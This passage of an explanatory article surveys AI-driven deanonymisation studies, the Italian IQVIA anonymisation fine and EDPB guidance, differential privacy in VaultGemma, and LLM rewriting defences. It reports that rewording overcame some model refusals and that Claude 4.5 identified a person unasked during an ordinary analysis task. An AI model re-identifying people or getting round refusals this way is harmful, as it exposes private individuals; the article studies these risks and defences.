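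| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | One account, divided by community | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit history split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | One account, divided by date | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

In the first test, the attacker had a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for their account on Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model had removed names, personal web addresses and usernames from the forum accounts. The 45.1% figure is uncertain because a separate analysis of the same test gives 33% at the same precision and pool size. At 99% precision, about 450 guesses can include only four or five mistakes, so a few wrong guesses made with high confidence could change the result considerably.

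The second test used people who had discussed films both in Reddit's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. The attacker saw only the films each person mentioned, with estimated ratings and dates. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten. The second group had only 241 people. The researchers left out anyone who hadn't mentioned any of the same films in both places, so recall among all users of these communities would be lower.

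For the third test, Lermen and colleagues split each person's Reddit comments into an earlier and a later profile, a year apart, each based on at least 100 comments. They added the later profiles of 5,000 other people as wrong answers. Two halves of one account are probably easier to match than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Matching two accounts also doesn't reveal a person's name unless one of the accounts already has a name attached.

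Lermen and colleagues summarise their results as up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near zero for the best older method. The 68% appears to come from the Hacker News test with the pool cut to 1,000 accounts. The split Reddit histories allow a fairer comparison because both methods searched the same 10,000 profiles. Recall there was 67.3% for the language model and 0.4% for the older method, but the older method used only the list of communities each person had posted in, while the language model had access to the comments. Lermen and colleagues did not test software that compares writing style, or a human investigator, so "best older method" means their adaptation of the Netflix attack.

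### Larger pools and missing people

Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the right person. These are the Hacker News results at 90% precision:

| Accounts in the pool | Search and comparison | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (estimate) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
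| 100 million (estimate) | 27.4% | 0% |

With the comparison stage, performance fell by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. The last two rows are extrapolated on the assumption that this decline continues well beyond the pool sizes tested.

All these results also assume that everyone the attacker looks for is in the pool. In practice, many people have no second account, and any match he finds for them is wrong. If π is the share of people who do have a match, then

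precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here *r* is the share of people with a true match whom the attack matches correctly, *w* is the share of them it matches to someone else, and *f* is the share of people without a true match for whom it still names somebody. Suppose *r* is 50%, *w* is 3% and *f* is 5%. If everyone has a true match, precision is 50/53, or 94%. If only 100 people out of 10,000 have one, the attack makes 50 correct matches and 498 wrong ones, 495 of them for people without a true match, so precision drops to 9%.

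The attacker can compensate by accepting only very confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their data can't establish this, because *f* would have to be about one in a million at that recall, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match. A single wrong guess among those 5,000 would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so the estimate must come from a threshold that produced no wrong guesses. But zero errors in 5,000 is also compatible with an *f* of about 1 in 1,700, which would make precision less than 2%.

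### Redacted interviews with scientists

The Anthropic Interviewer dataset is the closest real case to scrubbed text. In December 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic redacted some identifying details but left in people's descriptions of their work.

The AI interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to select 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for the publications. By Li's own checks, the agent found the right publication for six of the 24. Some were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. A paper with several authors narrows the search to a small group but does not by itself show which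 author gave the interview. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

Lermen and colleagues used their agent to try to identify 33 of the 125 scientists, at $1 to $4 per profile. They judged that it named nine correctly (27% of those tried, or 7% of all 125) and two wrongly. In the other 22 cases, it refused or gave no name. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the scientists' identities, so the researchers had to compare each transcript with the proposed person's public record. Even if they judged every case correctly, 9 right out of 11 is consistent with a true precision of about 52% to 95%.

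*AgentDoxx*, from Li's group at Northeastern University, extends the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 matches, or 3.4%. The first pass gave 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to the dataset instead of a person. The researchers repeated the search up to four times and generally kept a match only if the same name came up at least three times. This removes lucky guesses, but not mistakes the model makes every time. The 3.4% is probably a better guide to ordinary interviews than the 27%, which comes from scientists who had talked about their past research.

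Being identified could embarrass some of these people, who criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their technical skills. Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, in its script for the general workforce interviews, Anthropic promised participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

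### Simulated interviews and possible protections

The Northeastern group created 822 simulated interviews based on real people so that it could check guesses against known identities. It chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit's r/IAmA, a forum for answering questions from the public, and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model wrote an interview for each person using facts from those pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The five most successful of 15 attacking setups identified 47 to 48% of the people. These figures may be slightly high because the group's measure accepted similar names and would count "Michael Johnson" as "Michael Jackson".

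Finding the right page was the main difficulty. Once the person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time, but even the best setup found them for only 53% of the interviews. Counting only confident answers, the average setup identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research field and publications are easy to search and together often fit one person, while every member of a film's cast shares the same credit.

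With web search turned off, three models still identified 15 to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. By contrast, GPT-4o rarely gave the correct job for the ordinary Europeans described earlier. Many of the people in the simulated interviews were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, who probably appear on many more web pages than those Europeans do.

The group then tested several protections on 143 of the interviews:

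| Protection | Identified by the average setup | Identified by the best setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, and software removes them | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| An instruction tells the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

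The rates in the first row are high because the group chose only interviews that at least one setup had already solved. This selection might also explain some of the drop in the other rows, since an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt even without any protection.

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the reviewers had already removed most of what it looks for. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a period of time. False details worked better, but some models still named the right person, treating the details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the interview.

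The instruction had the lowest average, but it does little against a determined attacker, who can leave it out. It also changed what the models reported more than what they found. In 37% of cases where a model named nobody, the right name had already appeared in its search results.

Masking did not work well on real interviews either. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 Anthropic transcripts that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio masked them, three attacking models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the 53. The researchers' own method uses a model with web search to find risky details, then rewrites those passages. It reduced the number identified to between 0 and 7, but kept only about three-quarters of the information they wanted to preserve, compared with 96% for Presidio.

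### What an attempt costs

At $1 to $4 per profile, Lermen and colleagues' search cost roughly $4 to $15 for each of the nine scientists it identified, including the failed attempts. An attacker who searched all 1,250 interviews at the same price per profile and found 43 people would pay about $30 to $120 per person. A jealous colleague could afford that, and so probably could a company with a commercial reason to identify people, though someone would still have to check the matches.

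Collecting auxiliary data has also become cheaper. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

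This experiment used volunteers whose identities were already known, so it does not show that an agent can name the writer of an anonymous post. But an agent could do the slow work of checking every doctor on a register to find one who keeps bees, provided that a public page mentions the beekeeping.

### How far the results apply to scrubbed corpora

The people in the Hacker News test had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other people. Even if it is, precision would not carry over, because it also depends on how many of the people being searched for have a match.

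The scrubbing in that test was stricter than most web filters, but like them it left in employers, universities, local businesses and colleagues' names. Safe Harbor would have removed the employers and any towns, so the results apply less to hospital notes.

Some of the models may also have seen the Hacker News and Reddit posts during training. Lermen and colleagues found that recall at the highest precision improved when a model reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the results.

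It is unclear how well model refusals protect people. Lermen and colleagues do not report how many of the 22 scientists without a named match went unnamed because the model refused, and how many because the search failed. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a separate summary by Lermen, adds that small changes in wording overcame some refusals, and that nobody monitors how people use open models on their own computers. A model may also identify someone without being asked. When Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 invented records and an ordinary analysis task, it identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

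The biggest difference from a pretraining corpus is how much text the attacker has about each person. A Reddit username links hundreds of comments written over several years. If a corpus stores each comment separately and without its username, the attacker must first identify which comments belong to the same person. The radiologist's single post would give the attacker only a few details, as in the film test, although a job and a hobby narrow the search much more than a popular film does. If the post is still online, searching for a phrase that was left unchanged would be easier than any of these methods.

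## The Italian fine against IQVIA and legal tests based on outcome

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. European privacy law has no counterpart to HIPAA's list of eighteen identifiers. A company that wrongly treats its data as anonymous is still handling personal data, however many fields it has deleted, and must follow the whole regulation. In autumn 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied this test to a database of family doctors' records and fined its owner, IQVIA, 7 million euros.

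### A million patients without names

IQVIA analyses health data for drug companies and researchers. Its Italian subsidiary had built a database on about one million patients of 800 family doctors. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), all the doctors used the same practice software, and IQVIA paid for an add-on that copied patient records out of it. In return, the doctors got the software free. IQVIA used the records for studies that drug companies requested, and gave the companies only aggregated results.

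IQVIA said that a code had replaced each patient's name. According to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), which reproduces the Garante's press release, the database also held each patient's birth year, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. Some of the data went back to 2001. Because a patient's code never changed, anyone using the database could follow that patient from year to year.

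The removal of names had also partly failed. Doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, which the add-on did not strip, and IQVIA had not checked what it extracted, as Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, explains. The database therefore held direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, and health data for about 3,080 of them, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.)

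That is about one patient in 300, and Safe Harbor would have forbidden those details too. The other patients are a harder case, because much of IQVIA's database might have passed in the United States with exact dates and small places removed and with codes not derived from the patients' details.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, explain the European test. Data are personal if they relate to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an attacker doesn't need a name. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person doing both. The combination of job and hives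 can likewise single out the radiologist.

The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. A company can disregard a method of identification that is impossible, that takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or that the law effectively prevents. It must consider who can get the data, which outside sources exist and what they cost, and which technology is available or foreseeable. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection.

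The EDPB's draft gives no number for "insignificant", just as HIPAA gives none for "very small". But the EDPB takes a position on two questions that the American experiments left open. It includes friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, so a company cannot consider only strangers with a voter list. It also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. A success rate of 0.34% across thousands of patients would therefore not be enough to show that a dataset is anonymous if one of the notes was the radiologist's.

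The EDPB also warns companies not to rely on an attacker's lack of motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. The value of the data still matters where it would cover the cost of an attack. The search for the interviewed scientists cost $1 to $4 per profile, and at that price, cost no longer rules out many attackers.

### Singling out, linking and inference

Regulators usually divide the test into three questions from a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* gives the new names for them.

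| Question | Name in the 2026 draft | The radiologist's hospital note |
|---|---|---|
| Does a combination of details single out one person? | No Record Isolation | Her birth year, job and hives probably fit one woman in the state |
| Can someone link the record to other data about the same person? | No Linkage | A newspaper may have reported her father's death |
| Can someone infer something specific and meaningful about the person? | No Inference | Her job suggests her income |

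IQVIA answered that the code was a meaningless string, and that an assessment based on *k*-anonymity had given a final risk value of 3, which it called low. According to Hennis, the Garante replied that hashing (scrambling an identifier into an unreadable string) leaves the record just as unique. It added that *k*-anonymity covers only some of the columns and can leave a risk of singling people out.

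A rough calculation supports the Garante on the second point. Suppose the location data gave only one of Italy's twenty regions, and that patients were spread evenly over regions, sexes and 80 birth years. Each combination would then have about 312 patients, which looks very safe. Now suppose a neighbour knows three facts from someone's medical history, each true of one patient in 20:

312 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.04

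So a record with those three facts would usually be the only one in its group, and IQVIA's database held up to two decades of such facts. The neighbour would still need access to the database, and drug companies received only aggregated results. But the Garante held that the ability to re-identify patients was enough, whether or not IQVIA intended to.

In Hennis' summary of the decision, a dataset that fails any of the three questions is not anonymous. The EDPB's draft is more lenient, because failing a question only leads to further analysis. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, points out that a record can be unique without giving anyone a realistic way to distinguish the person and treat them differently. The draft is less clear about what passing proves. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that under one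 passage of the draft the data "can be presumed anonymous", while the wording elsewhere is less certain.

France's regulator, the CNIL, had reached a similar result four months before the Garante published its decision. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports that it fined IQVIA's French subsidiary 5 million euros over two health databases, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the CNIL relied on the permanent patient code, the richness of the data, and the possibility of matching it with public sources such as social media. The CNIL concluded that IQVIA's measures had reduced but not eliminated the risk of linking records to people, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's view that the risk doesn't have to be zero.

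### Whose means count

The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the writers that Deloitte might receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected.

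The court held that coded data are not automatically personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But that did not excuse the SRB from telling people who would receive their data. The EDPB explains that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew who everyone was at that point.

Hennis reports that the Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left the doctors, so IQVIA could not claim the position of an outside recipient. The ruling seems to offer that position to a company like IQVIA, since the doctors held the names and IQVIA was supposed to receive only codes. IQVIA described itself as only a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. The Garante disagreed because IQVIA had chosen and paid for the extraction tool, and it owned the database and used it for its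 commercial studies. Another company in the IQVIA group had also carried out the two risk assessments at IQVIA's request.

So the result depends on who arranged the transfer as well as on what the records contain. If IQVIA wants to continue, the Garante has given it 120 days to find a legal basis, inform patients and assess the risks. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves, with safeguards the Garante specified. I doubt 800 family doctors would do this better than IQVIA without a lot of technical help, but they would at least decide what data leaves their surgeries.

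The SRB ruling also gives little help to anyone who publishes data. If a recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the EDPB considers the data personal for both the recipient and that person. In an earlier case about a press release, the court considered the skills of investigative journalists because the release was meant for them. A hospital that put the radiologist's note on the open web would have to consider everyone who might read it.

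IQVIA said on the day of publication that it reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). It is unclear whether IQVIA has since appealed.

### When is a trained model anonymous?

In December 2024, the EDPB applied the same test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training text from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case, and a developer can support a claim of anonymity with evidence of how it filtered the text and how well the model resisted extraction attacks.

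The memorisation experiments suggest that an outcome-based legal test would give different results for different models. The largest Pythia model reproduced about a fifth of the email addresses it was tested on, which is hard to call insignificant even if some were guesses. A model fine-tuned on thoroughly scrubbed court judgments revealed almost none of the removed names, so its developer would have a better case. The radiologist's single post would probably leave nothing recoverable in a large model.

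But the developer has to consider everyone in the corpus. Public facts about politicians are personal data too, and commercial models can reproduce many of them. The draft's rule for datasets requires the risk to be insignificant for every person. If regulators apply that rule to models, a general chatbot could hardly qualify as anonymous.

A model that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis. Companies that scrape the web often rely on "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the rights of the people described. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend measures such as excluding certain websites before collection and filtering by syntax afterwards, which includes filters for email addresses. The EDPB treats such filters as a way to limit the personal data a company uses,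 so a corpus filtered like Dolma would normally still be personal data. HIPAA, by contrast, normally does not cover scraped web pages.

### Predictability against flexibility

A hospital that uses Safe Harbor can check most of its work before it releases anything, because software can easily search for the listed identifiers and the hospital doesn't have to predict which newspapers or registers an attacker might find. By contrast, the Garante fined IQVIA even though the company had two assessments that rated its database low risk.

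IQVIA did have some warning, because in 2023 the Garante had ruled against THIN, a company with similar data from family doctors. Mondaq's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* calls that decision controversial. Doctors stopped sending records to IQVIA that year, but it kept using the ones it had. The Italian and French decisions rest on much the same grounds, which is some evidence that firms can predict the outcome. But both concern the same corporate group and detailed medical histories under permanent codes, so a company can't learn much from them about a corpus of separate forum posts.

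Official advice on one case can be hard to apply to another. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the European Commission the board's comments on plans to make Google share search data with competitors, warning that the proposed measures "might not be easily transferrable or sufficient" in other cases. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the click data highly unique and accepted anonymisation of it backed by contracts.

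The draft guidelines offer firms a simplified approach that ignores differences between the data's possible recipients. This is easier and gives more confidence, but a firm may treat data as personal even when they are anonymous for some recipients.

The main advantage of an outcome test is that it can adapt to new technology. If a new tool makes identification realistic, the EDPB considers the data personal again, and whoever controls them is accountable for what happens next. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers stays the same however easy it becomes to search for someone's identity. But nobody can recall a corpus that thousands of people have downloaded. The EDPB recommends periodic checks but does not expect firms to redo assessments they made under the 2014 opinion.

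The European definition may change, because the Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. Talks were still under way in July, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026).

### American rules without a list

Some American rules outside HIPAA also depend less on a list of identifiers. Under California's consumer privacy law, as described in *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), information is de-identified only if nobody can reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures against re-identification and promise publicly not to attempt it. It must bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions, whereas Safe Harbor puts no such duty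 on recipients.

The US Justice Department went further in its 2025 Data Security Program, which restricts transfers of sensitive data about Americans to certain foreign countries. Removing identifiers generally does not exempt data from the program if the dataset is large enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026). Its lead author, Jacqueline Klosek of the law firm Goodwin, argues that AI has made anonymity temporary and that companies need to keep checking it. The experiments with search agents support her argument for people who leave detailed public traces, but much less for a patient whose note records only a common illness.

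HIPAA itself still offers both of its methods. HHS last amended the section that contains them in April 2024, according to Rijo.

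## Methods that do not depend on a list

A list of identifiers is unlikely to include beekeeping, so protecting a radiologist whose job and hobby together could identify them requires a method that doesn't depend on a list. Developers can limit how much any single passage changes the model, or rewrite passages to make personal details vaguer. Anyone planning to release documents can also estimate beforehand how easily each one could be traced to a person.

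### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of training data can change what a model is likely to become. It compares training on two corpora that are identical except for one unit, such as a single passage. Training involves random choices, so either corpus could produce many different models. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such corpora *D* and *D′* and any set *S* of possible models,

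Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

For example, *S* could be the set of all models that name the radiologist when someone describes her job and her hives. If ε is close to zero, including her post in the training text barely raises the probability of getting such a model. The definition also allows a small extra probability, δ.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of passages. In ordinary training, every passage produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make that passage more probable. The software averages the gradients and adjusts the model. Private training first clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length *C* if it is longer. An unusual passage then cannot pull the model further than any other. The software also adds random noise:

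average gradient = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_B + noise) / *B*

Here *B* is the number of passages in the batch, the *g*s are their clipped gradients, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ*C* for every parameter. Clipping limits each passage's influence, and the noise hides what remains.

Private training needs very large batches because the noise affects every parameter. With a billion parameters and a σ of 0.61, the noise's total length is about 19,000 times that of one clipped gradient, so the combined gradients from a few thousand passages would be much smaller than the noise. The problem is worse in larger models. Wang and colleagues show that the noise grows with the width of the model's layers while the clipped gradients do not, so making the layers four times as wide roughly halves the useful share of each update if nothing else changes.

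### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the beginning. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model used the same 13-trillion-token corpus as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models, with a privacy budget of ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 passages in each batch. It processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which shows that differentially private training can handle trillions of tokens, at least for a small model.

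To test memorisation, the researchers took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They also counted near copies, with up to 10% of the text changed. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none. If VaultGemma reproduced more than about three in a million passages, the test would probably have found at least one. However, the test would not detect everything a model had learned about a person. For example, a model could learn that a named person keeps bees without being able to copy 50 tokens of her post.

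The privacy came at a large cost in accuracy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google compares VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Performance suffers most on general knowledge, as we would expect from a method that stops the model learning from any one passage.

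Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma also states more falsehoods than Gemma 3. They had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used software to check each claim against the corresponding Wikipedia article. On average, the Wikipedia article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's. GPT-2 could not have trained on these Wikipedia articles, because they were written after its training ended. VaultGemma probably had trained on them, but seems to have gained little from it.

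No model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pretrained with differential privacy. Researchers were still using it as their example in November 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, moves from that model to private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, not personal details the model has already memorised from its pretraining corpus.

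### One sequence or three

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (about 700 words), not to each person. A short forum post would share a sequence with other documents, and a long article would be split across several.

If we ignore δ, an ε of 2 means that studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular sequence was in the corpus by at most e², or about 7.4. If the same fact about the radiologist appears in three sequences, a corpus without that fact would differ in all three, so the limit rises to e^(2 × 3), or about 403. The table applies these limits to an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that the corpus contains the fact.

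| Sequences with the fact | Largest change in odds | 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7% |
| 3 | 403 times | 80% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 99.99% |

The last row matters even for someone who posted only once, because Google included some documents up to seven times in its training mixture, though usually fewer than three, and its guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

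These figures are limits on what could leak, and actual leaks may be far smaller. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on text containing email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. They then gave each model the words before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. Without protection, two of the models reproduced at least half of the details that appeared ten times. With an ε of 5, none reproduced any, even after 50 repetitions. The formal limit for 50 copies is e²⁵⁰, a 109-digit number that is too large to rule out any leak in practice.

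Clipping without noise was less reliable. It delayed some leaks, but three of the four models still leaked at least half of the details that appeared 50 times. The experiment used identical copies of each detail, so it did not test what happens when 50 web pages describe the same person in different words.

In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. The method therefore keeps useful facts such as a governor's career, but it might also keep a private person's accident if two hundred news stories mentioned it. It also cannot help someone whose original page is still online, because an attacker can read the page directly.

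Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's text together when developers know which text belongs to which user. A company can do this with its customers' chats. For a web corpus, the developer would first have to find every passage about the radiologist, including passages by other people that don't name her, which is itself a linkage problem.

### Rewriting until a model stops guessing

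*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a comment that masking software would leave unchanged. The commenter mentions walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so the commenter probably lived there.

Their method uses one language model to find such clues and another to remove them. The first model reads the comment, tries to infer eight attributes of the writer, including age, job, location and income, and explains each guess. The second model then changes the phrases that gave the attributes away. The first model reads only the new version and tries again, until it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed number of attempts.

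They tested this on comments from 426 real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 in both roles, and compared it with a Microsoft service that masks names, places and similar details. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well the rewriting preserved the meaning of invented comments, on a scale where 1 means fully preserved.

| Version of the text | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
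| Original | 86.7% | n/a |
| Masked by Microsoft's service | 66.3% | 0.47 |
| Rewritten, 3 rounds | 45.3% | 0.67 |
| Rewritten, 5 rounds | 41.6% | Not rated |

Rewriting did better than masking on both measures, though people's ratings for meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments five times without seeing any guesses, the final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher.

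Most of the protection came from making details less precise. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the right country 46% of the time, but the right city only 1.3% of the time. This is the kind of change that would help the radiologist. Suppose her post now describes a woman in her forties who works in health care and has an outdoor hobby. If 1 in 15 people work in health care and 1 in 5 have such a hobby, the expected number of matches in her state rises from 0.0075 to

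6,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/15 × 1/5 = 5,000

But a model would learn nothing about radiology or bees from the new version. If developers rewrote every post this way, they would lose much of the specialised knowledge that makes such posts worth including.

### How good is the guesser?

Rewriting removes only the clues that the guessing model detects. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of this model limits the method, and that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might still succeed. In their main results, GPT-4 made the guesses, rewrote the text and served as the final examiner, so it could easily have missed the same clue all three times. They report that the results held up with other examiners, but those were models from 2024 or earlier, and the search agents described above can look for outside sources that match the text.

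The 41.6% also includes guesses that would be right without the text. When Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was relying on evidence in the text or on general expectations, it reported relying more on expectations after the rewriting.

The score covers only eight attributes, so it would miss a clue such as a father who died of a bee sting.

### Rewriting a whole corpus

With GPT-4, each round of the method cost up to 3.5 cents per comment. At that price, one round on Dolma 3's 9.7 billion web pages would cost about $340 million, even if the pages were as short as Reddit comments. Models have become cheaper since 2024, but the method still takes a lot of computing. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on rewriting training data, estimates that passing a corpus through a language model once takes at most about a third of the computing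 needed to train on it. Five rounds of guessing and rewriting would need ten passes, which at that rate would take more computing than three training runs.

Smaller models could cut this cost a lot. After training on 10,000 examples, one of Google's small models removed identifiers more accurately than the much larger Gemini Pro 1.5, so a single round with a small model looks affordable for trillions of tokens. But that experiment tested 108 kinds of listed identifier, such as driving licence numbers, and a small model might be much worse at noticing that a job and a hobby together point to one person. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to make the guesses, rewrite the text and judge the result on the user's own computer. This avoids sending private text to another company, but the protection then depends on a model that is worse at guessing than a larger one.

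Rewriting each document separately also misses combinations across documents. One of the radiologist's posts might mention only her job and another only her hives, and both could pass the test. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Unlike with masking, developers can tell the model to keep public facts. Researchers in one experiment invented 10,000 companies and treated each current chief executive's name as public and the successor's as secret. They trained models on three versions of the company descriptions, then asked the models questions about the companies.

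| Training text | Public questions answered | Secret questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Names masked by detection software | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The rewritten text kept most of the public knowledge and revealed none of the secrets. But the researchers had decided in advance what was public, whereas for real people a model would have to infer that from the page alone. If the radiologist's original post is still online, rewriting the training copy does not hide it. An attacker with both versions might also match them by meaning, as Lison and Anderson did with rewritten court judgments.

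### A shortlist for each document

Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose measuring the risk before a document is released. For each document, the audit produces a shortlist of people it could be about, with a statistical guarantee, such as a 95% chance that the shortlist includes the right person.

Suppose a hospital wants to release its scrubbed notes. It chooses an attack to simulate, such as software that compares each note with profiles of all its patients, and runs the attack on 100 notes whose patients it knows. For each note, the attack gives every patient a probability. The hospital then adds up the probabilities of the right patient and of everyone the attack considered at least as likely:

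score = sum of *p*(*y′*) over all patients *y′* with *p*(*y′*) ≥ *p*(right patient)

If the attack assigns probabilities of 40%, 25% and 10% to its top three candidates, and the right patient is third, the score is their sum, 0.75. A high score means that the right patient was far down the attack's list.

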